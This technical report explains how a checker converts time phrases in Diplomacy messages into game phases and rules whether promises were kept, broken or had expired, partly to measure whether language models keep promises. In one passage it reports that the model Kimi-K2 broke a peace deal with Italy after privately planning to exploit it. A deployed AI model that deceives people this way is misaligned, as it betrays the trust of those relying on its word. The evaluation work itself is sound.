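# Time Limits on Diplomacy Promises: Mapping Them to Game Phases and Deciding When They Expire

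## The Diplomacy calendar and the job of a promise checker

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players each run one of the great powers, negotiate, and then write their military orders in secret. They can promise each other anything, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises, which is one reason researchers use the game to test whether language models keep promises. Someone has to compare each promise with the player's later orders and decide how long the promise was binding.

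Suppose that in the talks before the fall 1901 moves, France and Germany agree not to attack each other "through 1902". Both keep to this for the rest of 1901 and all of 1902. In spring 1903, Germany orders its army in Munich into Burgundy, where a French army stands, and supports the attack with a second army from the Ruhr. France may have hoped for a renewal, but Germany did everything it had agreed to do, because the pact ran out with the last orders of 1902, one step before the attack. A careless reader of the record, human or machine, would see a promise not to attack followed by an attack and wrongly report a betrayal.

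### Units, centers and promises

The standard map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply center (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, *No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). Each center a power controls lets it keep one army or fleet, and the first power to control 18 centers wins. Russia starts with four centers, the other six powers start with three each, and the remaining 12 start with no owner.

All units are equally strong, so a lone unit can't push another out of its province. It needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. So players need each other's help to make progress, usually at a particular moment, and they have to ask for it beforehand. Because everyone reveals orders at the same time, no player can wait to see whether a partner has helped.

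*The Rules of Diplomacy* (Renegade Game Studios, 2023), the sixth edition of the official rulebook, lets players say or write whatever they like, and no agreement binds them. It also requires a date on every set of orders, starting with Spring 1901, then Fall 1901, then Spring 1902, and so on. Players can make promises with no date, or with one as loose as "for now".

### The five phases of a game year

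A phase is a step of the game in which players give one kind of order. Each game year has five phases, always in the same sequence.

1. Spring movement. Each unit may hold, move, or support another unit. A fleet at sea may also convoy an army across the water. A unit without an order holds.
2. Spring retreats. If an attack has dislodged a unit (driven it out of its province), the owner must retreat it to an adjacent province or disband it. The unit can't go to an occupied province, to the one the attacker came from, or to one that a standoff left empty. No other unit moves.
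3. Fall movement. The orders are the same as in spring.
4. Fall retreats. The choices are the same as after the spring moves.
5. Winter adjustments. A power with more centers than units may build new units in those of its home centers that it still controls and that stand empty, or it may waive the builds. A power with more units than centers must disband the excess.

Then the next year starts with spring movement. Players can order attacks on occupied provinces only in the two movement phases, though a retreat can also take a unit deeper into someone else's territory.

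Sources use the words "turn" and "phase" differently. The rulebook divides the year into two "turns" of six months each. It splits the spring turn into four phases and the fall turn into five, because it counts negotiating, writing orders and resolving them as separate phases. This report treats those three steps as one movement phase. Some software documentation calls each of the five steps listed above a "turn."

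### Names for the phases

Three naming schemes for phases matter for a program that reads game records. The first comes from the open-source Python engine of Paquette (2019), which runs games and stores their history. Its short codes give the season as a letter, then the year, then the kind of phase as a letter (M for movement, R for retreats, A for adjustments).

The second scheme belongs to DAIDE, the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, a formal language that Diplomacy bots use to exchange messages with a game server and with each other. Albert, a rule-based bot by Jason van Hal, is one of the best-known programs that use it. The DAIDE message syntax (2010) assigns each of the five phases its own three-letter token.

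The third comes from the Judge, a program that has run games by e-mail since Ken Lowe wrote the first version in the late 1980s. The current version is called njudge. Players can send the Judge orders for a future phase by putting them under a line that names the phase.

| Phase | Python engine | DAIDE | njudge line for future orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring movement | S1902M | SPR 1902 | PHASE Spring 1902 Movement |
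| Spring retreats | S1902R | SUM 1902 | PHASE Summer 1902 Retreat |
| Fall movement | F1902M | FAL 1902 | PHASE Fall 1902 Movement |
| Fall retreats | F1902R | AUT 1902 | PHASE Fall 1902 Retreat |
| Winter adjustments | W1902A | WIN 1902 | PHASE Winter 1902 Adjustment |

The DAIDE tokens look like everyday season words but have narrower meanings. SUM and AUT refer only to the retreat phases, so a program that maps the word "autumn" in a message to AUT will skip the fall moves.

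According to *Syntax for Orders* (1991), njudge reads only the first letter of the season and of the phase, so "Spring Retreat" and "Summer Retreat" are equivalent. The Judge holds orders for a later phase until that phase arrives, and can detect some errors in them only then. It does not hold broadcast messages this way. The Judge also puts short phase codes in its mail. A sample message in *The Diplomacy Judge User's Manual* (Blau, 2004) has F1905M in the subject line, which is how the Python engine would write it.

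A player who uses the njudge line has to give the season, the year and the kind of phase. "I'll support you next spring" gives only the season, so the reader has to work out the year and the kind of phase.

### Center ownership and skipped phases

Supply centers change hands once a year, after the fall moves and any fall retreats. A power takes a center if its unit is there at that point, and keeps it after the unit leaves until another power's unit ends a fall there. A unit that enters a center in spring and leaves in fall doesn't change who owns it. So if Germany tells England "Belgium is yours in 1902", the position after the spring moves can't show whether England got it.

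Sources differ slightly on exactly when ownership changes. A DAIDE server sends out the new list of owners right after the fall retreats, or after the fall moves if there are no retreats. *How To Play*, the guide to the online Diplomacy site Backstabbr, puts the change at the beginning of winter, and Paquette, Lu and colleagues place it inside the adjustment phase. The difference doesn't affect players, since nobody gives an order in between, but it can affect a program that looks up owners by phase code. Whoever writes one should check which code the new owners first appear under.

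The record may omit phases in which nobody has anything to decide. Backstabbr holds a retreat phase only if an attack has dislodged a unit, and a DAIDE server can likewise skip a turn without retreats and announce the next one. If no unit is dislodged all year and every power ends the fall with as many units as centers, the year may have only two phases. Centers can still change hands in such a year, for example when two powers each take one from the other.

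This makes it a bad idea to measure the length of a promise by counting entries in the log. It is safer to number the phases by the calendar, whether or not they took place:

n = 5 × (year − 1901) + k

where k runs from 1 for spring movement to 5 for winter adjustments. Fall movement 1901 is then phase 3, winter 1902 is phase 10 and spring movement 1903 is phase 11. The pact between France and Germany has a time scope, the span of phases in which it binds, that runs from 3 to 10. The attack on Burgundy falls on 11. In a quiet game the log might jump straight from F1902M to S1903M, and the numbers would still come out right.

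Sorting the codes as plain text puts them in the wrong order. F comes before S in the alphabet, so fall 1907 would land ahead of spring 1901. The Python engine uses its own comparison function to put its stored histories in game order.

### When players may talk

In a face-to-face game under the official rules, players negotiate for 30 minutes before the first movement phase and for 15 minutes before each later one. After that, Renegade Game Studios forbids conversation while players write and read orders, before and during retreats, and during winter adjustments. Players therefore have to agree on any winter build before the fall moves, when nobody yet knows who will get one.

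Online sites don't all follow this. Backstabbr does, allowing messages in the spring and fall order phases but not during retreats and builds. On webDiplomacy, the restriction is a setting called "Rulebook Press" ("press" is the players' word for messages). When JP48 (2024) asked about it in the forum thread *Rulebook Press*, another member answered that it allows messages only during movement, and added that players can get around it by agreeing beforehand what to do in the retreat or build phase, though many don't bother. In *Funny builds phase behaviour* (2020), a member called Claesar explained that the setting is there to imitate face-to-face play. The existence of this setting suggests that players in the site's other games can write to each other in any phase.

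Researchers who run games between language models must make the same choice. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness, built on the Python engine, that shows each model the board, passes on its messages and submits its orders. The models negotiate before movement phases, for up to three rounds in the benchmark runs. In each round they all write at once, either privately to one power or to everybody. A promise in these games should therefore always fall under a movement code. In a game with open messaging, it could also fall under a retreat or adjustment code, such as S1902R or W1902A, and "this turn" would then start from a different phase. A checker has to find out when a game allowed messages before it interprets any dates.

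### What a checker reads and what it returns

A checker is a program, a language model or a person that compares the promises in players' messages with the orders those players later gave. It needs the timestamped messages, the orders, and the positions of the units. Paquette's engine stores all three by phase code and sorts the messages within each phase by the time they were sent. It also keeps the result of every order, so a checker can tell a successful move from one that bounced off another unit.

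The code S1902M covers both the spring 1902 moves and the messages players sent each other before them. A promise made in those messages can apply to orders as early as the ones under the same code, and a checker that starts with the next phase will miss them.

The checker needs the units' positions because an order can be missing for innocent reasons. If Germany promised to support a French move into Belgium and gave no such order, the checker has to determine whether any German unit was close enough to do it. A language model's support may also be missing because the order was written incorrectly. In the benchmark of Duffy and colleagues, the engine rejected roughly 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid, and the harness makes a unit hold if a second attempt also fails.

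A model may also no longer have a record of what it promised, even though the checker still has the original message. After each negotiation, the harness prompts the model for a summary and includes a warning that the full exchange won't be available when the model chooses its orders. A promise about the coming moves is likely to appear in that summary, but one about the year after next has to be carried through several summaries.

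The checker assigns each promise one verdict: kept, broken, expired, lapsed, released, or undetermined where reasonable readings of the dates disagree. The pact through 1902 is easy because it has an explicit end date, and the checker only has to convert "through 1902" into W1902A.

Actual play is less tidy. In one game that Duffy and colleagues describe, the model Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy in fall 1906 to pull two armies back "this turn". If Italy complied, France would move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany, the two could discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps, and Italy would have peace. Italy complied in full, but France invaded in spring 1908, which the paper calls a betrayal of the agreement.

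The calendar places the message in phase 28 and the invasion in phase 36, with two whole movement phases in between. In the message, "this turn" applies to the Italian withdrawal, and the peace has no end date. Duffy and colleagues may well still be right, because the French army that threatened Rome was in Tuscany as a result of the deal, and the model's private diary shows a plan to use it. But the verdict depends on how long a peace without an end date lasts, which the phase codes don't specify.

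## Deciding between kept, broken and expired

The rules for deciding whether a promise was kept, was broken or has expired are easiest to state when the promise already has a first and a last phase, like the French and German pact through 1902. In practice, a checker has to convert the players' time words into phases before it can apply the rules.

### The promise record

A checker should store each promise as a record with eight fields. The table shows these fields for Germany's side of the pact and for an invented message in which Germany tells France, "At some point in 1902 my army in the Ruhr will support your army from Picardy into Belgium."

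| Field | Pact | Support promise |
|---|---|---|
| Promiser | Germany | Germany |
| Recipient | France | France |
| Content | No attack on France | The Ruhr army supports Picardy to Belgium |
| Kind | Restraint | Action |
| First phase | F1901M | S1902M |
| Last phase | W1902A | W1902A |
| Condition | None | None |
| Source message | Talks before the fall 1901 moves | Talks before the spring 1902 moves |

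The pact binds both players, so it needs a second record with France as the promiser. If Germany attacks, only Germany has broken its word.

Most of these fields come from research on multi-agent systems, which studies how independent programs ("agents") interact. In *Resolving Commitments Among Autonomous Agents*, Mallya, Yolum and Singh write a commitment as C(id, x, y, p), where the debtor x owes the creditor y the condition p. Each commitment has a unique identifier, id, because someone who promises twice to pay $5 owes two payments. Similarly, a promise of support in spring and another in fall need two records, and one support order can't satisfy both. But players also repeat themselves, especially when they have several rounds of messages before each move, so the checker should normally merge two messages that have the same content and time scope.

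Some promises create a new record each time their condition is met. *Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015), which presents a language for specifying commitments, gives the example of a merchant who will ship goods within five days of payment. Each order and its payment create a new instance of the commitment, which needs its own shipment. "Whenever Austria attacks you, I'll support you the turn after" works the same way. Each Austrian attack creates a new record, and the checker can fill in its first and last phases only after that attack.

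The content field also has to specify who must carry out the promise, if that matters. Mallya and colleagues contrast turning on the lights, which anyone could do for the debtor, with teaching a graduate course, where it may matter who does it. The promise in the table requires an order from the German army, while "You'll have Belgium by winter" comes true even if England provides the support.

### Numbering the slots

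From here on, the phase numbers start at zero, which makes each of them one lower than in the earlier formula:

slot = 5 × (year − 1901) + s

Here s runs from 0 for spring movement to 4 for winter adjustments. S1901M is slot 0, S1902M is slot 5 and W1902A is slot 9. Because the numbering starts at zero, dividing a slot number by 5 gives the number of years since 1901 as the quotient and s as the remainder, which together identify the phase. The pact runs from slot 2 to slot 9, and the German attack in S1903M falls on slot 10.

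The deadline stays at 9 with slot numbers, but counting log entries would shift it. If 1902 had no retreats and no adjustments, the fifth entry counting from S1902M would be F1903M at the earliest. A promise for the five phases of 1902 would then last most of a year longer, and the attack in S1903M would look like a breach.

Paquette's engine keeps messages and order results only for phases that took place, so a lookup under S1902R (the Spring 1902 retreat phase) may return nothing. The checker should treat a missing phase as one in which nobody gave an order.

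### The verdict rules

A promiser breaks a promise of restraint at the first slot within its time scope in which they give a forbidden order. If the scope ends without such an order, the promise is kept. If a forbidden order comes later, the verdict changes from kept to expired, but the promise still counts as kept in any tally. The separate label is useful because a careless checker reports these cases as betrayals.

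A promise of action is kept when the promiser first does what it promised in a slot within the scope. If the scope ends before that happens, the promise is broken, provided the promiser could have kept it.

Temporal logic, the branch of logic for statements whose truth changes over time, has a short notation for this. Let h(t) mean that the promiser gives a forbidden order in slot t, and q(t) that it does the promised act in slot t. For a time scope from a to b, the promises are:

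Restraint: G[a,b] ¬h (always within [a,b], no forbidden order)

Action: F[a,b] q (at least once within [a,b], the promised act)

G requires a condition to hold in every slot from a to b, and F requires it to hold in at least one. *Commitments Among Agents* (2003) defines the same two operators as a universal and an existential quantifier over a time interval. Since "not always not h" means the same as "at least once h", a program needs only one search routine, which looks for an act between two slots. If it finds the act, it returns "broken" for a promise not to do it and "kept" for a promise to do it.

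Some promises of action cover more than one occasion. "I'll support you in both seasons" requires an order in slot 5 and another in slot 7, so the checker should split it into two records with one slot each.

When a checker borrows code or notation, it matters whether an interval includes its end points. Mallya and colleagues include both ends, but in Cupid an event has to happen before the right-hand end. A promise that runs through slot 9 would therefore need an upper limit of 10 in Cupid.

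A power breaks a promise not to attack by ordering the attack, even if the attack bounces. Likewise, if Germany orders the support it promised, it keeps its word even if the support fails. In the message syntax of the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, such a failure can appear as CUT, which means that an attack cut the support, or as NSO ("no such order"), which can mean that the partner never ordered the move.

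### Why silence keeps one promise and breaks the other

Suppose Germany gives no order that affects France during the whole of 1902. It has kept the pact and broken the support promise. Mallya and colleagues work out the earliest moment at which an observer can know the outcome of each kind of commitment:

| Kind of promise | Earliest slot at which it can turn out kept | Earliest slot at which it can turn out broken |
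|---|---|---|
| Restraint over [a,b] | b | a |
| Action over [a,b] | a | b |

In Duffy and colleagues' harness, a unit holds if a language model can't produce a valid order for it. A hold rarely breaks a promise of restraint, but it doesn't give the support that the model promised. A model that often writes invalid orders will therefore seem better at keeping promises of restraint than promises of action, whatever it intended.

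The asymmetry also affects mistakes about the time scope. Setting the last phase too late can only increase the number of promises of restraint judged broken, because an attack counts in more phases. It can only reduce the number of promises of action judged broken, because the promiser has more chances to act.

### Why a verdict stays open

After the spring 1902 moves, Germany has neither attacked France nor supported it. The checker can't give a final verdict on either promise yet.

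Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with the same problem in software. Runtime verification checks whether a particular run of a program satisfies a given property, often one written in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but a monitor only ever sees a finite beginning. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three values:

- true, if every possible continuation satisfies the formula
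- false, if no possible continuation satisfies it
- inconclusive in all other cases

They argue that using only two truth values would mislead, because a tester needs to know whether a property really holds or may still be violated. Once the events so far have settled whether the formula is true or false, later events can't change the result, so the monitor can report it as soon as it is certain.

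Both German promises are inconclusive, or open, after the spring moves because Germany could still attack in the fall, support France, or do neither.

A Diplomacy checker can sometimes settle a promise sooner than a general-purpose monitor because it uses the rules of the game. The support promise runs to slot 9, but players can order support only in movement phases, and the last of those is F1902M (slot 7). If Germany doesn't give the order then, no legal continuation can fulfil the promise, so the checker can settle it without waiting for winter.

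The three values also show why an end date matters. "Always no attack", with no last phase, can become false at any time but can never become true after a finite number of moves, because another attack is always possible. If a checker gave the peace between Kimi-K2 and Italy no end, it could only judge the promise broken or open, so the checker needs a default horizon.

A promise's time limit can be an event instead of a date. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a program where nothing bad may happen before a certain function runs. If the function runs before anything bad happens, the property is true whatever happens later. "I won't enter the English Channel until you've taken Belgium" has the same form, and the checker sets the promise's last phase when the recipient takes Belgium.

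*The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, uses four values, splitting inconclusive cases such as open promises into possible violation and possible conformity. On that scale, a pact that hasn't been broken yet counts as possible conformity, and support that hasn't been given yet counts as possible violation. Using these values as final verdicts when a game stops early affects the betrayal rate.

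### The commitment life cycle and the word "expired"

Neither promise so far has had a condition, but many Diplomacy promises do. Multi-agent researchers have a standard way to track conditional promises. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) describes a commitment as a promise by a debtor to a creditor to bring something about if a condition, called the antecedent, comes true. The commitment then moves between states. The table leaves out the state for suspended commitments.

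| State | When a commitment enters it | Verdict here |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The debtor has made it, and the condition isn't true yet | Open |
| Detached | The condition has come true | Open |
| Satisfied | The promised result comes about | Kept |
| Violated | The condition has come true, but the result never can, or the debtor cancels at this stage | Broken |
| Expired | The condition can never come true | Lapsed |
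| Terminated | The creditor releases the debtor, or the debtor cancels before the condition comes true | Released, or lapsed if the debtor cancelled |

An unconditional commitment starts as Detached, so in this scheme a debtor who cancels it has violated it. Diplomacy players may not see a violation if a partner openly ends a pact before attacking. The rules for notice belong with open-ended pacts.

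The word "expired" has another meaning in this literature. For Telang and colleagues, a commitment expires when its condition becomes impossible. Chopra and Singh use the word in the same sense but add deadlines, so a merchant's offer expires if the customer doesn't pay within ten days, and the merchant violates it if the customer pays but the goods don't arrive in time. In Singh's (2019) *Service-Oriented Computing* lecture slides, a buyer's commitment to pay expires if the goods never come and the buyer never pays.

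In this report, those promises have lapsed, and "expired" describes a promise whose time scope has ended, like the pact in spring 1903. The closest state in the research literature is Satisfied. In *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith define a maintenance commitment, in which the debtor sustains a condition until a discharge condition comes true, such as a promise to keep a lawn green until the end of the year. When the year ends, the commitment is Satisfied. If a commitment-tracking program is reused for Diplomacy, its count of expired commitments is therefore not the number of pacts that ran their full term.

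Another difference is that a debtor can repair a lapse in a maintenance commitment but not in an "always" promise, as Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2014) explain in *Maintenance Commitments and Goals*. If the commitment is to keep grass green, the grass may turn brown for a while, as long as the debtor makes it green again.

The "always" and maintenance readings give different results if, say, a German army enters a demilitarized Burgundy in spring and leaves in the fall. Germany broke the promise in spring under "always", but under the maintenance reading it repaired the problem by leaving. The stricter "always" reading seems better for Diplomacy, because France had to write its fall orders with a German army next to Paris. But a player who withdraws has behaved differently from one who marches on, so the checker should note the withdrawal.

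### Conditions that never come true

A condition needs its own deadline. Telang and colleagues use the example "The package has arrived by 11am". If the package hasn't arrived at ten o'clock, the condition is false but can still become true, which is no longer possible after eleven. Kimi-K2's offer to Italy depended on Italy pulling back two armies in F1906M. If Italy had left them in place, the offer would have lapsed after that phase. Italy moved them, so France's side of the deal came into force.

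Exchanges within a single phase are harder to judge. France and Germany might each promise support in F1902M if the other gives it too, but neither can check the other's order before submitting its own. If only France gives support, Germany has broken its promise, because the condition came true. If neither does, both conditions are false and both promises lapse, so two players who each planned to cheat would have no broken promise on their records. The checker can avoid this by treating the exchange as two unconditional promises whenever the players clearly agreed to the deal in their messages.

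Sometimes a promise's dates make it useless. Mallya and colleagues mention a hotel coupon that expires today but applies only to a future spring break. A promise of military support "this winter" is similar, since nobody can order support in W1902A. That promise expires unless its wording has another reasonable reading.

Mallya and colleagues also describe a "warranty paradox", in which a customer rents a car on Friday with a promise of a replacement if it breaks down, but the office is closed all weekend. Suppose Germany tells Italy: "If Austria attacks you this year, I'll attack Austria before the year is out." If Austria attacks in spring, Germany can still act in the fall. If Austria attacks in the fall, no movement phase is left that year, so the promise expires. Mallya and colleagues consider a commitment that can't be resolved as bad for the creditor, here Italy, as a breached one.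 A checker that measures honesty shouldn't treat the two as equal, but a player who makes many such offers may be doing so on purpose.

### When the promised act becomes impossible

Telang and colleagues treat a commitment whose condition has come true as Violated as soon as the promised result becomes impossible, even if the debtor was unable to perform. This rule is simple to apply, but a study of whether players keep their word would then fail to distinguish players who couldn't keep a promise from those who chose to break it.

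Suppose Germany promises support from the Ruhr in F1902M only. In the spring, England dislodges the army there, and it has nowhere to retreat. If no other German unit can stand in for it, the promise lapses, because Germany never had a chance to keep it. If Germany instead moves the army to Kiel in the spring, the army can't give the support because Kiel doesn't border Belgium. The promise is then broken, because Germany chose to move.

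The recipient can also make a promise impossible to keep. If France moves its army out of Picardy before the agreed phase, Germany has no move to support, and Germany's promise lapses.

A longer time scope makes this harder. If Germany promised support at some point in 1902 and lost the army after the spring moves, it had one opportunity to give that support, so the promise is broken under the definition used here. That is harsh on a player who meant to help in the fall, so the checker should store the reason with the verdict and let researchers count these cases separately. It should add a similar note when a support order is invalid.

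Promises of restraint don't need this exception for attacks, since a unit can always hold.

### Release and replacement

Only the recipient of a promise can release the promiser. If France writes "Don't bother with Belgium, I'm moving south" before the fall moves, Germany no longer owes it support. In Mallya and colleagues' scheme, no operation can change a commitment after a breach. So if France forgives an attack, the two may well make a new pact, but the old one stays broken. Since the pact between France and Germany has two records, one for each country's half, France can release Germany from its half while still being bound not to attack.

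Players can also replace one agreement with another, usually without mentioning the old one. According to *Coding Press*, a page about the bot Albert, the bot gives each kind of arrangement its own duration. Peace lasts a long time, and an agreed order lasts for the turn. A new arrangement overwrites a conflicting old one only if it lasts at least as long.

A one-turn deal doesn't cancel a peace agreement. Suppose France and Germany are at peace, and France invites Germany to bounce a French army in Burgundy this spring, perhaps to keep the province empty. A checker should treat the invitation as permission for that one order and leave the rest of the agreement in force.

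### When the wording has several reasonable readings

All these rules assume that a promise has one time scope, but its wording often allows several. The checker should then store every reasonable pair of first and last phases and work out the verdict for each. The promise is broken if it is broken under every pair, not broken if it is broken under none, and undetermined otherwise.

Suppose Germany writes, "I won't attack you for the next year," before the fall 1902 moves. That could mean for the next twelve months (slots 7 to 11) or until the end of 1903 (slots 7 to 14).

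| German attack | Slots 7 to 11 | Slots 7 to 14 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1903M (slot 10) | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| F1903M (slot 12) | Expired | Broken | Undetermined |
| S1904M (slot 15) | Expired | Expired | Expired |

The rule resembles the three values of Bauer and colleagues, but it considers possible readings of the promise instead of possible continuations of the game. Further moves usually settle an open promise, but only another message can clear up an ambiguous phrase, for example if France asks what Germany meant.

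The rule's result depends heavily on which readings are on the list, because one far-fetched reading is enough to turn a broken promise into an undetermined one. Whoever builds the checker should settle the list before looking at the later orders, so that knowing about an attack doesn't influence which readings seem reasonable.

### A pact and a support promise, phase by phase

This example applies the two records from the start of this section to a quiet year. England has an army in Belgium. In both spring and fall, France attacks it from Picardy and Germany's army in the Ruhr holds. No attack dislodges a unit, and every power ends the fall with as many units as supply centers.

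| Slot | Phase | What happens | Pact (slots 2 to 9) | Support (slots 5 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | S1902M | The Ruhr army holds, and France bounces | Open | Open |
| 6 | S1902R | Not played | Open | Open |
| 7 | F1902M | The Ruhr army holds, and France bounces again | Open | Broken |
| 8 | F1902R | Not played | Open | Broken |
| 9 | W1902A | Not played | Kept | Broken |
| 10 | S1903M | Munich attacks Burgundy with support from the Ruhr | Expired | Broken |

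Germany promised to support France at some point in 1902, so even if France is annoyed after the spring moves, Germany can still keep the promise in the fall. If Germany had said "this spring", the promise would have been broken in slot 5.

The pact stays open after the fall moves because some checkers count a hostile retreat or build as a breach. Neither phase takes place in this game, so the log goes from F1902M to S1903M. The checker compares slot 10 with the pact's last slot, 9, and closes the pact as kept before it reads the new orders. It then finds the attack on Burgundy and changes the verdict to expired.

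A support order from the Ruhr in F1902M would have kept the second promise, even if an English attack had cut the support. If Germany had instead attacked Burgundy in that phase, it would have broken both promises, because the army in the Ruhr can carry out only one order per phase and would have been supporting the army from Munich.

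## Turning "next spring" and "this year" into phases

Before the fall 1902 moves, Germany writes to France, "I'll support you into Belgium next spring." The promise record needs a first and a last phase, but the message gives neither. A checker can work them out in five steps.

1. Find the time phrase and the act it belongs to. Here "next spring" belongs to the support.
2. Fix the phase in which the player sent the message, here F1902M.
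3. List the phases that the phrase could reasonably mean when someone says it in that phase.
4. Strike out the readings that the conversation or the board excludes.
5. Store the first and last phase of every reading that remains.

In this case only S1903M remains, and it goes into both fields. If two or more readings remain, the checker works out the verdict under each and reports "undetermined" when the verdicts differ.

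Finding the right time phrase takes care because one message often contains several acts, and the phrase may apply to only one of them. In Kimi-K2's offer to Italy, for example, "this turn" applied only to the Italian withdrawal.

### Anchoring a phrase

Researchers call this kind of conversion time normalization. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "three days ago", which means August 22 if someone says it on August 25, 2024. The phrase can't be converted to a date without an anchor, which here is the day it was said.

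Most systems for this task build on TimeML, a markup language for times and events in text. Its TIMEX3 tag marks a time expression and records its value in a standard form. HeidelTime, a rule-based multilingual program from 2010, and SUTime, a software library from 2012, find time expressions and fill in those values. For a news story, the anchor for a relative expression such as "next spring" is normally the publication date.

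For a Diplomacy message, the anchor is the phase in which the player sent it, and "now" includes the orders of that phase.

The anchor for a time phrase can change partway through a text. *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications* (2026) describes articles that mention "October last year" and then just "November". Readers understand this as November of last year, but the system tested in the paper may pick the wrong year because it interprets each phrase relative to the publication date. Diplomacy players write the same way. If Germany says in 1902, "In 1904 we go for Russia. In the fall I'll support you into Warsaw," the support is due in F1904M, but a checker that anchors every phrase to the sending phase would put it in F1902M.

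Late answers cause a similar problem. Suppose France proposes in S1902M that both armies stay out of Burgundy "this turn", and Germany agrees only in F1902M. In DAIDE, the formal language for bots, the dates of an agreement count from the proposal, however late the acceptance comes. Bots also shouldn't try to agree on something that lies wholly in the past, so Germany's late answer creates no promise. A human player who writes "fine, let's do that" in the fall probably means the fall moves, so for messages in plain English, the checker should date the promise from the acceptance if the proposed phase is already over.

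### Why an ordinary date tool isn't enough

Giving each game year a set of real dates isn't enough to make existing date software work for Diplomacy, because the software may define seasons differently. The Python library of Su and colleagues, for example, defines winter as December to February, so winter runs into the next calendar year. In Diplomacy, winter 1902 is the last phase of 1902, and everything in 1903 comes after it.

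The word "this" is also a problem, because the library resolves it to a unit inside the current larger unit. "This January" in a text of November 1037 therefore means January 1037, ten months earlier. A past date can be right for a news report but never for a promise. If Germany says in F1902M that it will support France "this spring", spring 1902 has passed, so the promise can only refer to S1903M.

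In the instructions that Su and colleagues wrote for language models, "next" plus a month means that month in the current year if it is still ahead, and in the following year otherwise. Applied to seasons, that rule would make "next fall" in S1902M mean F1902M. Many English speakers would call that "this fall" and keep "next fall" for F1903M, so both phases belong on the list. The instructions are also inconsistent about "last" plus a month. For a text dated March 1, 1998, their rule makes "last February" February 1998, but the worked example beside it gives February 1997.

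The library has separate operators for a stretch of time that follows the anchor and for a single point some distance away from it, a distinction worth copying. Three weeks counted from April 12, 2024 can be the whole stretch from April 13 to May 3 or only May 3. "I won't attack you for two turns" describes a stretch, and "I'll support you in two turns" describes a point.

### How well language models resolve relative dates

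Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest splitting up the job of turning a message's time expressions into phases, rather than asking a language model for the phases directly, as someone building a checker today probably will.

Su and colleagues tested models on 313 annotated time expressions from a standard set of news texts. To score on an expression, a model had to find it and produce exactly the right interval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 38 percent right when it wrote the intervals directly and 49 percent when it wrote short programs that used the library to compute them. GPT-4.1 got 51 percent by writing programs. A much smaller model reached 59 percent after training on the task. In a sample of 20 of the smaller model's errors, 14 were expressions it had failed to find, so its score understates how well it resolves the phrases it does find.

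*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) is closer to the Diplomacy problem because its questions state the anchor date. It introduces a benchmark with 11 types of calendar question and tests seven models. One type covers phrases such as "this Monday", "next Monday" and "the Monday after next", and the best of three small open models gave the exact answer to only 24.2 percent of these questions. On 500 more natural questions covering all 11 types, GPT-5-nano got 73.2 percent right without any examples and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 57.8 percent.

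These are all small or inexpensive models, and the strongest models of 2026 may do much better. The scoring is also harsh. An answer to a weekday question has to include the time of day and the time zone, and one wrong character makes it fail. More importantly for promises, the benchmark accepts only one date for "next Monday", although people disagree about which Monday that is. A model that picks the other Monday is marked wrong even if its arithmetic is correct.

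Worked examples in the prompt helped some models a lot. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 10.2 to 51.8 percent on the natural questions with eight solved examples of the same type. GPT-5-nano got worse with eight examples, but at least part of the drop came from missing answers, which count as errors.

*Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) splits a similar task in medicine between a neural model and ordinary code. The model finds phrases like "within five weeks" and links each one to its instruction, and the code then computes the date from the day of the visit. When a date is wrong, a person can see whether the model linked the wrong phrase or the code converted the right phrase incorrectly.

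The same division suits Diplomacy even better because there is little arithmetic to do. Every game year has five phases, and a lookup table covers most time expressions players write.

### A table of common phrases

The table gives the time scope of nine phrases, depending on the phase in which a player sends the message. It applies to promises about moves, support and attacks. Where a cell contains "or", the phrase is ambiguous.

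| Phrase | Sent in S1902M | Sent in F1902M | Sent in W1902A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this turn" | S1902M | F1902M | W1902A or S1903M |
| "next turn" | S1902M or F1902M | F1902M or S1903M | S1903M |
| "this spring" | S1902M | S1903M | S1903M |
| "next spring" | S1903M | S1903M | S1903M |
| "this year" | S1902M to W1902A | F1902M to W1902A | W1902A, or S1903M to W1903A |
| "next year" | S1903M to W1903A | S1903M to W1903A | S1903M to W1903A |
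| "by winter" | S1902M to F1902R | F1902M to F1902R | S1903M to F1903R |
| "until 1904" | S1902M to W1903A or W1904A | F1902M to W1903A or W1904A | W1902A to W1903A or W1904A |
| "for two turns" | S1902M to F1902M | F1902M to S1903M | S1903M to F1903M |

A program can compute the spans from the slot numbers, which start at 0 for S1901M. Let a be the slot of the message and Y the first slot of its game year, so Y = 5 × ⌊a/5⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Then:

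- "this year" runs from a to Y + 4
- "next year" runs from Y + 5 to Y + 9
- "until" a year N runs from a to 5 × (N − 1901) − 1 if N is excluded, and to 5 × (N − 1901) + 4 if N is included

For a message in W1902A, a is 9 and Y is 5, so "this year" read literally covers only slot 9. This makes most promises pointless, since nobody can attack or support anyone in a winter phase. If Germany says "I won't attack you this year" during the 1902 adjustments, it almost certainly means 1903, because the next moves are in spring 1903 and, with the fall over, 1902 already feels finished. The checker can therefore rule out the literal reading for attacks and support, but not for "I won't build any fleets this year", because Germany might build fleets in W1902A.

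"This turn" works the same way in winter. It has to mean S1903M in a promise of support, but it means the current phase in a promise about builds.

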